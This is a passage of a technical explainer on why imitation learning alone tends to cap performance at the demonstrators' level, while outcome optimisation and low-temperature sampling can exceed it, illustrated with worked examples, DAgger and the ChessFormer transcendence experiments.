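# Imitation learning versus outcome optimisation: why copying human demonstrations does not by itself yield superhuman performance

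## Learning from examples and learning from results

Imitation learning and outcome optimisation are two ways of training a computer program to make decisions. In imitation learning, training adjusts the program to match recorded examples of what people did. In outcome optimisation, the program makes its own decisions, a score measures how they turned out, and training adjusts the program to raise the score. Most outcome optimisation methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with trial and error.

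The two approaches draw on different kinds of human knowledge. People can often show how to do a task without being able to program it, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) starts from that fact. One of its early examples is ALVINN, a late-1980s driving system from Carnegie Mellon University in which a very small neural network learned to turn camera images into driving actions. People can also recognise a good result without knowing how to reach it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the examples of a mathematical answer that can be checked against the known result and a software patch that can be run against its tests. Engineers can combine the approaches, as they did in AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that imitated human games before it learned from results.

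The difference between learning from examples and learning from results matters to anyone who wants a program to outperform people at a task. A program that only copies people has nothing but their behaviour to learn from, and it is not obvious how it could become better than they are.

### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes both approaches with the same terms and notation. A state, s, is everything the program needs to know to choose an action, such as the position on a chessboard, or a robot's joint angles and the obstacles around it. An action, a, is one of the choices available in that state. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in s. Barto defines a policy the same way in *Reinforcement Learning*. In modern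 systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, which are changed during training.

A demonstration is a record of the states a demonstrator encountered and the actions they took in them. For example, an operator may steer a robot by joystick while a computer logs each state and command. The demonstrator can also be a hand-written control program or another trained policy. Many papers use "expert" instead of "demonstrator", which assumes a level of skill the demonstrator may not have. Santana points out that human demonstrators overshoot turns and hesitate, and a faithful copy will reproduce both habits.

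A reward is a number that scores what happens. In a maze, a designer might give −1 for every step that passes, to encourage short routes, or +100 for reaching the goal and −10 for hitting an obstacle. The return, G, is the total of the rewards from a given moment onward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a return of 10. The same policy earns different returns on different occasions because chance affects both the program's choices and the world's response. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average over those occasions. In a board game with no draws and no discounting, where the only reward is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, the expected return is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing.

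Pure imitation learning needs states and actions but no rewards. A data set of chess games can train an imitator even if it omits the results.

### Two update rules

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats copying as a prediction exercise. The trainer breaks the demonstrations into separate pairs of state and action, feeds each state to the network, and compares the network's output with what the demonstrator did. When the actions are distinct choices, such as chess moves, the error on one pair, known as the loss, is

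loss = −log π(a | s), where a is the demonstrator's action.

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.36 if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 70%, 3.00 if it gave 5%, and zero if it gave 100%. The training algorithm, gradient descent, then shifts θ slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over the whole data set many times. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) stress in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, that the learner receives only the action the demonstrator took, never the probabilities behind it. If drivers at a junction turn right 80% of the time, the network has to estimate that figure from many records of individual drivers' choices.

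The policy gradient, the basic method for learning from results, begins with the learner's own behaviour. The program plays a whole game, drawing each move at random according to its current probabilities. Once the result is known, an algorithm called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, goes back over the game and changes the parameters for every decision in it:

change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s), where a is the learner's own action.

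Here α is a small step size, G is the return from that decision onward, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move θ that makes action a more probable in state s. A positive return makes the action more likely, and a negative return makes it less likely. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the same idea for a whole episode, adding up these directions for all the actions and weighting the sum by the return.

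*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the REINFORCE loss as −log π(a | s) multiplied by the return, meaning the rewards still to come. If the actions came from a demonstrator and every return were 1, this would be the cloning loss.

Behavioural cloning and the policy gradient treat different things as mistakes. Behavioural cloning penalises any departure from the demonstrator, so the loss rises when the program favours a brilliant move the demonstrator did not play and falls when it copies the demonstrator's blunder. The policy gradient treats every action that precedes a poor result as a mistake, even if the action was good. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a program that plays a perfect opening, errs in the middle game and loses. The update makes the good opening moves less likely too. Only averaging over many games separates the opening from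 the later error, because the opening will also appear in games that the program wins. Practitioners reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, such as the average return from that state, so that an action becomes more likely when it does better than usual.

Learning from results is less efficient than learning from examples. Verma explains that every word of a demonstration gives a language model information, but a model learning from results must finish an entire attempt before it gets a score, which may be a single bit.

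### One position, three moves

The two rules can lead to very different choices. Suppose a game position offers three moves, A, B and C, and draws are impossible.

| Move | How often people choose it | How often it wins | Contribution to the copy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 35.00% |
| B | 25% | 55% | 13.75% |
| C | 5% | 80% | 4.00% |

A perfect copy of these people plays A, B and C in the same proportions, so its win rate is the sum of the last column, 52.75%. Further training on the same data will not raise this figure, because the copy is already perfect. Its average cloning loss is about 0.75, the lowest that any policy can reach on this data. A policy that plays C 98% of the time, and A and B 1% of the time each, wins 79.45% of its games. Its cloning loss is about 4.38, nearly six times as high, so it is much worse than the copy by the standard of imitation, even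 though it is a much stronger player.

Policy-gradient training immediately moves the policy away from the perfect copy. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average returns are 0 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.60 for C, and the policy's own average is 0.055. The simplest policy keeps one adjustable number per move and converts the three numbers into probabilities. The average gradient for each number is then the move's probability times the gap between its return and the policy's average, which gives −0.039 for A, +0.011 for B and +0.027 for C. B becomes slightly more likely at first because its return is above the policy's average. As C becomes more common and the overall win rate passes 55%, B falls below the average and becomes less likely too. The policy ends up playing C nearly always and winning 80% of its games.

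The result in this example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the learner sometimes plays C, which it must do to find out that C is good. At the start it does so in only one game in twenty. If no one had ever played C, a perfect copy would give C a probability of zero, and an update that relies on the learner's own moves would have nothing to reinforce. The second assumption is that the win rates are fixed in advance. In a real game the value of C depends on what comes after it, and a player who cannot follow it up may win less often with C than with A.

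### Three meanings of "superhuman"

People call a program superhuman when it is better than the average demonstrator, the best demonstrator in its data, or the best living human, which are very different achievements. Suppose one player in twenty always plays C, and that player accounts for all of the 5% of choices that were C. The policy that learned from results is then far better than the average demonstrator and as good as the best one. We can't tell from the data whether it beats the best living human, who may never have contributed a game and may know a fourth move. Similarly, a program that learned from amateur chess and now defeats every amateur in its data could still lose to any professional.

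For games, the usual yardstick is the Elo rating, which takes its name from Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised it for chess. Only the gap between two ratings has a meaning. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, 10^(−200/400) is 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76. The stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games. Because the scale is relative, a rating from one pool of players need not match the same number from another, which complicates comparisons between programs that have only played each other and people who have only played people.

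### The same two signals in language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of a word. Developers commonly train such a model in stages:

- Pretraining adjusts the model to predict each next token in a very large body of text.
- Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on chosen examples, typically instructions with good responses.
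- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use the cloning loss, though few people who wrote the pretraining text meant it as a demonstration. In Verma's example, a model that has only been pretrained may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, because quiz questions often come in lists. Fine-tuning on demonstrations teaches it to answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to maximise the expected reward of its own tokens, rather than the likelihood of tokens someone else wrote.

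### The demonstrator ceiling

Many researchers conclude from the form of the cloning loss that a pure imitator can at best match whoever it copies. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of work on robot hands, calls demonstrations "an upper bound that the policy cannot exceed". According to the survey, engineers must define a measure of performance, which a reward provides, and optimise it to exceed that bound. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) makes an equally categorical claim about imitation, and presents a method that uses weak demonstrations to guide reinforcement learning and then exceeds them. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the limit remains "even with perfect imitation".

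Verma holds the same view. He fine-tuned a model on traces of people using a search engine who judged the first results inadequate and searched again with a better query. On a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma's diagnosis is that it had learned what searching looks like but not when a second search is worthwhile. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that imitation limits a model to its demonstrators' level, because this model did worse than its demonstrators rather than matching them and improving no further. In Verma's own reinforcement learning runs, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, but the share of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts fell by about three points. He concludes that training on reward removes the limit set by the demonstrator more readily than it removes the limits of the underlying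 model.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis make a more careful claim. They say an imitator is "not in general intended to outperform the expert", and they list exceptions, mostly methods that add some way of correcting or refining what the expert did. Because their claim is about what imitation is intended to do, it allows for an imitator outperforming the expert by accident.

The strong claim also refers to a single "demonstrator", but large data sets of games or text come from thousands of people of very unequal skill. The claim can therefore be read in at least two ways, with the ceiling at the level of either the average demonstrator or the best one. In the three-move position, the average demonstrator's level is 52.75%. If one player in twenty always chooses C, the best demonstrator's level is 80%, and an imitator could improve a lot before reaching it.

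## What copying converges to, and why copies often do worse than the original

With unlimited data, a model that only copies demonstrations ends up performing at the level of the average demonstrator. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for an idealised learner, then examines models that do outperform the people they copied. Real copies often do worse than the average demonstrator because their data are limited, their mistakes lead them into unfamiliar situations, and the demonstrator may have had information they lack.

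### The average of the demonstrators

Suppose k demonstrators have the policies π₁ to πₖ. For each state, one of them, picked at random with equal chances, chooses an action. The learner receives the state and the action but not the demonstrator's name. The recorded actions then follow the average of the demonstrators' policies:

π̄(a | s) = [π₁(a | s) + … + πₖ(a | s)] / k

The average cloning loss, also called the cross-entropy, is lowest when the learner's probabilities equal those of π̄. For example, if the demonstrators choose one of two actions 75% of the time, a policy that gives that action a probability of 75% has an average loss of 0.56. Raising the probability to 90% increases the loss to 0.65, because the added penalty on the rarer action is larger than the reduction on the common one. Lowering it to 50% increases the loss to 0.69. With unlimited training data, a network flexible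 enough to represent any policy will therefore converge to π̄.

As in the three-move position, a policy's expected reward is the sum of each action's probability times its reward. A policy halfway between two others therefore earns a reward halfway between theirs, a property called linearity. Writing R(π) for the average reward over all states,

R(π̄) = [R(π₁) + … + R(πₖ)] / k ≤ the highest R(πᵢ).

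If three demonstrators score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the copy scores their average, 0.6. That is better than the weakest demonstrator but 0.3 below the strongest, and more data will not change this. The copy equals the best demonstrator only if all of them are equally good. Proposition 1 of the paper is only that some demonstrator does at least as well as the copy, but its proof shows that the copy's score is exactly the average.

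Zhang and colleagues treat each decision separately, over a fixed set of test situations, but in a game the early moves determine the later positions. The conclusion still holds if each demonstrator plays whole games and the state contains everything that matters. A perfect copy starts from the same positions as the demonstrators and plays each move as often as they did, so it reaches each next position as often as they did. The same is true at every later move, so the copy earns the demonstrators' average reward over the whole game.

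The proof assumes unlimited data, a perfectly flexible network and equal shares of data from each demonstrator. The first two conditions are never met, which usually leaves the copy below the demonstrators' average. The third matters less. If the 0.9 demonstrator supplied half the data and the other two a quarter each, the copy would score 0.675, and no fixed shares could raise its score above the best demonstrator's 0.9.

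The assumption that all the demonstrators face the same situations is more important. If each person recorded only the problems they were good at, the copy could combine their strengths. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such uneven weighting might let a copy beat every demonstrator, but leave the analysis to future work. The proof also assumes that the copy samples actions at the probabilities it learned. Lowering the temperature, which makes the copy favour its most probable action, can be enough for it to beat the best demonstrator.

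A trainer can also raise the average by discarding weak demonstrators. Without the one who scored 0.3, the copy would score 0.75. But the trainer needs scores to decide whom to discard, and pure imitation doesn't use them.

### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration records only what followed the demonstrator's own action. If every recorded driver slows down before a bend, the data contain no evidence on whether taking it faster would be safe. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) makes the related argument from learning theory that demonstrations give only positive feedback, so a careless teacher who omits an important example can leave the learner with a wrong rule and no way to discover the error. A learner that can propose its own answers and find out which are wrong can correct the rule, provided the feedback is truthful.

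Demonstrations also omit the reason for a choice. A driver who brakes may be reacting to a pedestrian or to the car in front, and both may be in the same camera image. The learner has to infer which one mattered from correlations alone.

Finally, the cloning loss does not distinguish harmless deviations from disastrous ones. In one chess position, a second move may be just as good as the demonstrator's, while in another, every alternative loses the queen. Two copies can disagree with the demonstrator equally often and have equal losses, even though one chooses equally good moves and the other blunders. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that earlier interactive methods "neither require nor benefit from information about the cost of actions", and develop a method that uses this information.

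The same problem arises with language, where one answer can be expressed well in many ways. Supervised training penalises harmless rewordings of the demonstrator's answer as well as factual errors. Goldberg doubts that this is a serious handicap, because supervised training works well in practice.

### How small errors grow over a long task

An imperfect copy will sometimes act differently from the demonstrator, and its actions then determine which states it meets next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss of performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

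In this argument, performance is measured by cost, which is between 0 and 1 at each of T steps. Suppose that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. In the states that the demonstrator visits, the copy chooses a different action a fraction εₜ of the time at step t, and the average of εₜ over the T steps is ε.

Until its first mistake, the copy is on the demonstrator's path. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. After it, the copy may be in states that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most T in total. Adding up over all the steps gives

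extra cost ≤ T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = εT².

For an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10, out of a possible total of 100. If each mistake cost 1 and had no after-effects, the expected extra cost would be only 0.1. The bound is somewhat loose because it counts all 100 steps even when the first mistake comes late. If the error rate is the same at every step, counting only the steps from the first mistake onward gives an expected cost of about 5. Around 90% of runs contain no mistakes, so that cost comes entirely from the other 10%, some of which go wrong almost from the start. For a task of 1,000 steps with the same error rate, the bound is 1,000, which is the highest possible total cost, so it no longer guarantees anything.

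The bound describes a worst case. Some tasks do show quadratic growth, but growth can be much slower when mistakes correct themselves. For example, a car that drifts slightly towards the edge of a wide road can drift back. The risk is greatest when a small deviation leads to states the demonstrator never entered, because the copy has no examples of how to recover from them.

### DAgger

A natural remedy is to collect demonstrations in the states that the copy actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, do this with a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

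1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the trainer fits a first policy to the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy and records the states it visits, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The demonstrator supplies the action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. The trainer adds these pairs to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
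5. The cycle repeats from step 2, and at the end the trainer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In some versions, the demonstrator takes control for part of step 2, especially in early rounds, when a poor policy would otherwise spend most of its time in states a better one would never visit.

In the εT² bound, ε is the error rate on the demonstrator's states, whereas DAgger trains for a low error rate on the learner's own states. If a policy has error rate ε on its own states, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

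The bound grows linearly with T if u stays small however long the task is, which happens when the demonstrator can recover from any mistake within a few steps. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 3, the bound is 0.3. If a mistake is irreversible, like driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10. DAgger also needs enough rounds, and at least one policy of the kind being trained must imitate the demonstrator well on all the collected states.

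Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Training the copy on more laps driven by a person did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one new lap of training data, the policy never fell off.

In Super Mario Bros., the copy often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its data never included Mario standing right beside one. A copy trained with DAgger eventually learned to get free, because its own runs added that situation to the data.

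A third test, on handwriting, produced a smaller gain. The program read words one letter at a time and used each guess to help with the next. Ordinary supervised training, which always supplied the correct previous letter, reached 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger reached 85.5%. Ross and colleagues point out that the program's own predictions affect only a small part of its input in this task. In a driving game, one bad turn can change the whole image the program sees.

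DAgger requires someone to label the states the learner reaches, which is expensive or impossible in many applications, and most imitation learning still uses a fixed set of recordings. DAgger's standard of success is also the demonstrator's performance. The labels give the learner better information about what the demonstrator would do, but no information about what would have worked better.

### When a longer task carries no extra penalty

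The εT² bound holds for a given error rate per step, assuming the worst case after a mistake. Starting from the number of demonstrations instead gives a more favourable result for ordinary behavioural cloning. Suppose again that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. The learner chooses among M candidate policies that also pick one action per state, including the demonstrator's own.

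The cloning loss for a whole demonstration is the sum of −log π(a | s) over its steps, which equals −log of the probability the policy gives the full series of actions. The demonstrator's policy gives every recorded series a probability of 100%, so its loss is zero. Training must therefore end with a candidate that matches every recorded action.

A candidate is bad if it would depart from the demonstrator at some point in more than a fraction p of episodes. The probability that a bad candidate matches n independent demonstrations is less than (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−pn). With M candidates, the probability that any bad one matches them all is therefore less than M × e^(−pn). For a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, this bound is 1% when p is 0.0184. So with at least 99% confidence, the copy follows the demonstrator from start to finish in about 98% of episodes or more.

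This calculation does not depend on the length of the episode. Longer episodes give a bad candidate more opportunities to go wrong, but each demonstration also contains more actions to test it against. If an episode's total score lies between 0 and 1, as in a game that is won or lost, the copy's expected score is at most 0.0184 below the demonstrator's, whether a game lasts 100 moves or 10,000.

This result requires the range of the total score and the difficulty of the learning problem to stay fixed as the task gets longer. If each step can earn a point, a single departure can lose up to T points, so the possible shortfall grows linearly with T. The difficulty stays fixed if the policy reuses the same rule at every step. But if the learner must choose a separate rule for each step from M options, there are M^T candidate policies, and the number of demonstrations needed for a given p grows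 roughly in proportion to T. When both the score range and the difficulty grow this way, the quadratic penalty returns.

A demonstrator whose choices vary at random is also harder to copy, because the learner has to estimate how often the demonstrator makes each choice. The error in such an estimate typically shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. Even in the most favourable case, the guarantee only limits how far the copy falls short of the demonstrator. More data can close that gap, but the copy is not guaranteed to do better than the demonstrator.

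The argument also assumes that the demonstrator's policy is one the learner can choose, which may explain why extra laps did not help in Super Tux Kart. The learner calculated its steering from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen with a linear formula, which probably could not reproduce a person's steering however many laps it had. The mismatch was more fundamental in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state and the learner had only features of the screen image.

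### When the demonstrator and the learner have different information

It can be impossible to match a demonstrator who has information the learner lacks. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the demonstrator knows which. The demonstrator always opens the door with the prize and scores 1. A learner without that information observes only that the demonstrator opened each door half the time. If it copies those frequencies perfectly, it opens a door at random and scores 0.5 on average.

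If the learner could check behind a door first, for a penalty of 0.1, it could score 0.9. But the demonstrator never needed to check, so no demonstration includes checking, and the copy never does it. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) makes the general point that when demonstrator and learner observe different things, matching the demonstrator's return may require quite different behaviour. Training on results could find the policy that checks first, if the learner sometimes tried checking.

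Giving the learner more information can also make it perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images showing the road and the car's dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very accurately from this light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that waits for the light never starts braking. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard masked has to use the view through the windscreen, and it drives well.

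This failure is called causal confusion, where the copy bases its actions on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced it in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the learner's input. For comparison, they trained other copies on the original images or, in tasks without images, with random noise in place of the previous action. All the copies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. As the data grew, the comparison copies approached the demonstrator's score, while the copies given the previous action needed far more data to do so or never did. In Pong, the copy given the previous action had a lower prediction error than the comparison copy but scored worse.

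The previous action is a particularly common source of confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Suppose a driver changes action at only one recorded step in fifty. A policy that always repeats the last action will be right 98% of the time, but once the car has stopped, it will never start again. Its prediction error is low because the steps that matter most make up so little of the data.

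Something similar seems to happen in more realistic driving. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one copy received the car's recent path and another did not. The copy with the history predicted the demonstrations better, with an error of 0.83 against 0.99. But it drove worse, covering 145 units of distance against 269 and having about 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision figures varied widely, by 5.7 and 2.6 respectively, so the gap between their averages is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the result fits the controlled experiments, and other groups have also found that adding history makes cloned drivers worse.

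More demonstrations of the same kind may not remove the confusion, because the misleading cue is just as reliable in the new data. A trainer has to break the link between the cue and the action, for instance by switching on the brake light and asking whether the demonstrator would brake. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could ignore any chosen part of its input, then tested which parts it should use, either by asking the demonstrator about selected states or by running the network with different parts ignored and comparing the rewards. The second method uses information about results, so it is no longer pure imitation.

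Language models have a version of the private-information problem. Goldberg describes an argument that he credits to a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI. It concerns questions that a model must answer from what it learned in pretraining rather than from a supplied text. A person writes the correct answer to such a question, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce it. If the model already has the relevant knowledge, this teaches it to use that knowledge when asked.

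If the model lacks the knowledge behind a demonstrated answer, it may memorise the answer, which helps little with other questions. Or it may learn the more general habit of giving specific, confident answers whether or not it has any basis for them. Even entirely true demonstrations can encourage the model to invent things, because it learns only to produce answers of the same form, without the source that the demonstration's writer had.

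Trainers cannot easily avoid this, because they do not know exactly which facts a model has learned. Adding demonstrations of "I don't know" has the same problem. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about people will refuse some it could have answered. Goldberg expects similar trouble when developers train one model on another's answers, since the two will have learned different facts. The new model may invent answers to questions that only the original could answer, and refuse questions that the original could not answer, even when it could answer them itself.

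Training on scored answers should discourage a model from making up answers in the long run, because made-up answers are usually wrong and earn low scores. The model can learn to say "I don't know" this way only if it sometimes says so during training, so Goldberg suggests starting with some supervised examples. The scoring must also rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer but below a correct one, and Goldberg warns that this balance is hard to get right.

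His claim that the argument "provably holds" is too strong. The argument identifies a way in which demonstrations can encourage invention, but does not measure how often they do. Some readers of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning which updates the whole network could teach it the missing facts, as pretraining does. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which models trained on demonstrations invented less than both the original models and those given further reinforcement learning. Someone pointed out in reply that the comparison with reinforcement learning pooled models of different sizes, and that the advantage appeared only in the largest. More fundamentally, the InstructGPT measure counted invented details in tasks such as summarising a supplied text, whereas Goldberg's argument is about questions where the model has no text to rely on.

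## When a copy outperforms everyone it copied

The proof that a copy matches its demonstrators' average score applies only if the copy chooses each action as often as they did. A copy that favours the most common actions can score higher than the best single demonstrator in its data, which Zhang and colleagues call transcendence.

### Lowering the temperature

The temperature, τ, controls how closely a program's choices follow the probabilities it learned. In the usual formula, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

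new probability of a = π(a | s)^(1/τ) / (the sum of the same quantity over all actions)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the most likely action. If the program learned from many people, the most likely action is the one they chose most often, so a low temperature works like a vote in which each person can split their vote among several actions.

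A vote helps only if people's errors differ. Suppose a chess position has one good move and three bad ones. Players find the good move 40% of the time and play each bad move 20% of the time. In a second position, 70% of players make the same tempting mistake and the other 30% find the good move. The table shows how often a perfect copy finds the good move in each position.

| Temperature | Scattered errors | Shared error |
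|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.02% |

In the first position, the errors cancel out, so at a temperature near zero the copy always plays the good move, even though every player misses it more than half the time. In the second position, a low temperature amplifies the error, so the copy always plays the mistake.

Whether the copy beats the players overall depends on how common each type of position is. Suppose a fraction s of positions are of the shared-error type, all players have the same habits, and each good move earns a point. A player then averages 0.4 − 0.1s points per position, and a copy at near-zero temperature averages 1 − s, so the copy is ahead when s is below two-thirds. In a real game, some positions matter far more than others, so a few shared blunders in critical positions could cancel the gains elsewhere.

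In the three-move position, a low temperature would reduce the copy's win rate from 52.75% to 50%, because the copy would always play A, which is the most common move but also the weakest.

According to Proposition 2 of the paper, the copy beats the best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if a copy that always takes the top choice would beat that demonstrator. Propositions 3 and 4 describe two cases where the top choice is always a good one.

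Proposition 3 concerns a single demonstrator who sometimes acts at random and otherwise chooses perfectly. Suppose there are 30 legal moves, one of them best, and the demonstrator picks at random 90% of the time. The demonstrator then plays the best move 13% of the time (the remaining 10% plus a thirtieth of the 90%) and each other move 3% of the time. A copy that always picks the demonstrator's most frequent move plays perfectly, even though the demonstrator was wrong 87% of the time.

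In Proposition 4, each demonstrator is perfect in one type of situation and picks at random in the rest. With three demonstrators, four possible answers and equal numbers of each type of situation, each demonstrator is right half the time, because they are always right in their own speciality and right a quarter of the time elsewhere. In every situation, the right answer has a probability of 50% in the pooled data and each wrong answer about 17%, so a copy that always picks the most likely answer is always right.

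Both propositions assume that errors are completely random, but human errors are often systematic, because beginners make the same mistakes. The proofs therefore show that transcendence is possible, but not how often to expect it from human data.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the effect in real games. They took about a billion games played by people on the website Lichess between January and October 2023 and made three training sets by capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500. On each set they trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with 50 million parameters. They named each model after its cap, as in ChessFormer 1000.

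The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Their input did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The records included the results, but the training treated them as more text to predict, not as rewards.

For the evaluation, each model played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, 100 at each of three difficulty levels. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers had already rated the three levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142 by playing them against programs that imitate human players of known strength. The ratings use the Glicko-2 system, which also estimates each rating's uncertainty. A gap in Glicko-2 ratings means roughly the same as an equal gap in Elo ratings.

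At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though one passage of the paper puts ChessFormer 1000 nearer 1450. By the Elo formula, ChessFormer 1000's lead of 450 to 500 rating points over the strongest player in its training data gives it an expected score of about 93 to 95 out of 100 games against that player. ChessFormer 1300's lead of 200 points gives it an expected score of about 76. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed the ratings in its data.

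To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers took positions from 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at the low temperature and sampled other moves it might have played at a temperature of 1. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move. The low temperature raised the average estimate from 37.8% to 39.95%, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The gains were uneven, exceeding five percentage points in some positions. This fits the explanation that a weak player plays reasonably until a blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

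The researchers attribute ChessFormer 1500's failure to a lack of diversity in its training data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. As evidence, they measured how much players' choices varied in the same position and found that the average variation fell as the rating cap rose. Their scale runs from 0, where everyone plays the same move, to 1, where players spread evenly over all the legal moves.

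This evidence is suggestive, but it has two weaknesses. The measure covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which excludes most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. It also doesn't account for which moves are good. If 70% of players find the best move and 30% make one particular mistake, the position gets the same score as one where those percentages are reversed, but voting helps in the first case and hurts in the second.

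Another possible explanation for the results is that 1500 is close to the limit for a network of this size playing without a board. That could explain why two models with different training data finished at about 1500 and the third did not pass it. Training larger networks on the same three data sets would help to distinguish between the explanations.

A rating of 1500 is far below master strength. A 1500-rated player should score only about two points in 100 games against Stockfish's level 5, which is rated 2142. The International Chess Federation awards its FIDE Master title at 2300 and its grandmaster title at 2500. Its ratings come from a different pool of players, so the comparison is rough, but an 800-point gap would mean scoring about one point in 100 games against a 2300-rated player. ChessFormer is therefore superhuman only in the sense that it beats the best demonstrator in its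 data. Models that copy a chess engine play much better, but the engine was already stronger than any person.

The paper also reports that lower temperatures improved the answers of several language models (163 million to 7 billion parameters) to questions about Wikipedia passages. This supports the idea that low temperature removes errors, but the experiment did not test transcendence, because it did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text. Overall, Zhang and colleagues claim only that the models removed errors. They see nothing in the experiments to indicate that the models found solutions beyond a human expert.

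### Combining what different people know

Voting is only one way for a group to outperform its members. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways for an imitator to do so:

- Skill denoising: everyone addresses the same questions and makes different errors, which cancel out.
- Skill selection: people know about different subjects, and the imitator answers each question as the relevant specialists would.
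- Skill generalisation: the imitator combines facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could.

To test these, the researchers built a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as who was born where, and gave everything in it a fictional name so that no language model could have been trained on the facts before. Simulated experts, each with an incomplete or partly false version of the graph, wrote short paragraphs about it. The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs, then asked the models to complete facts.

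In the denoising test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the correct answer while the other 80 scatter over many false ones, so the correct answer is the most common. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own, as the averaging proof predicts.

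Skill selection covers a case excluded by that proof, which assumed that every demonstrator contributes equally in every situation. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical questions correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a perfect copy gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% on both subjects, without any change in temperature. The copy scores 60% if they contribute equally to both subjects, and 42% if each writes 80% of the text on the other's subject.

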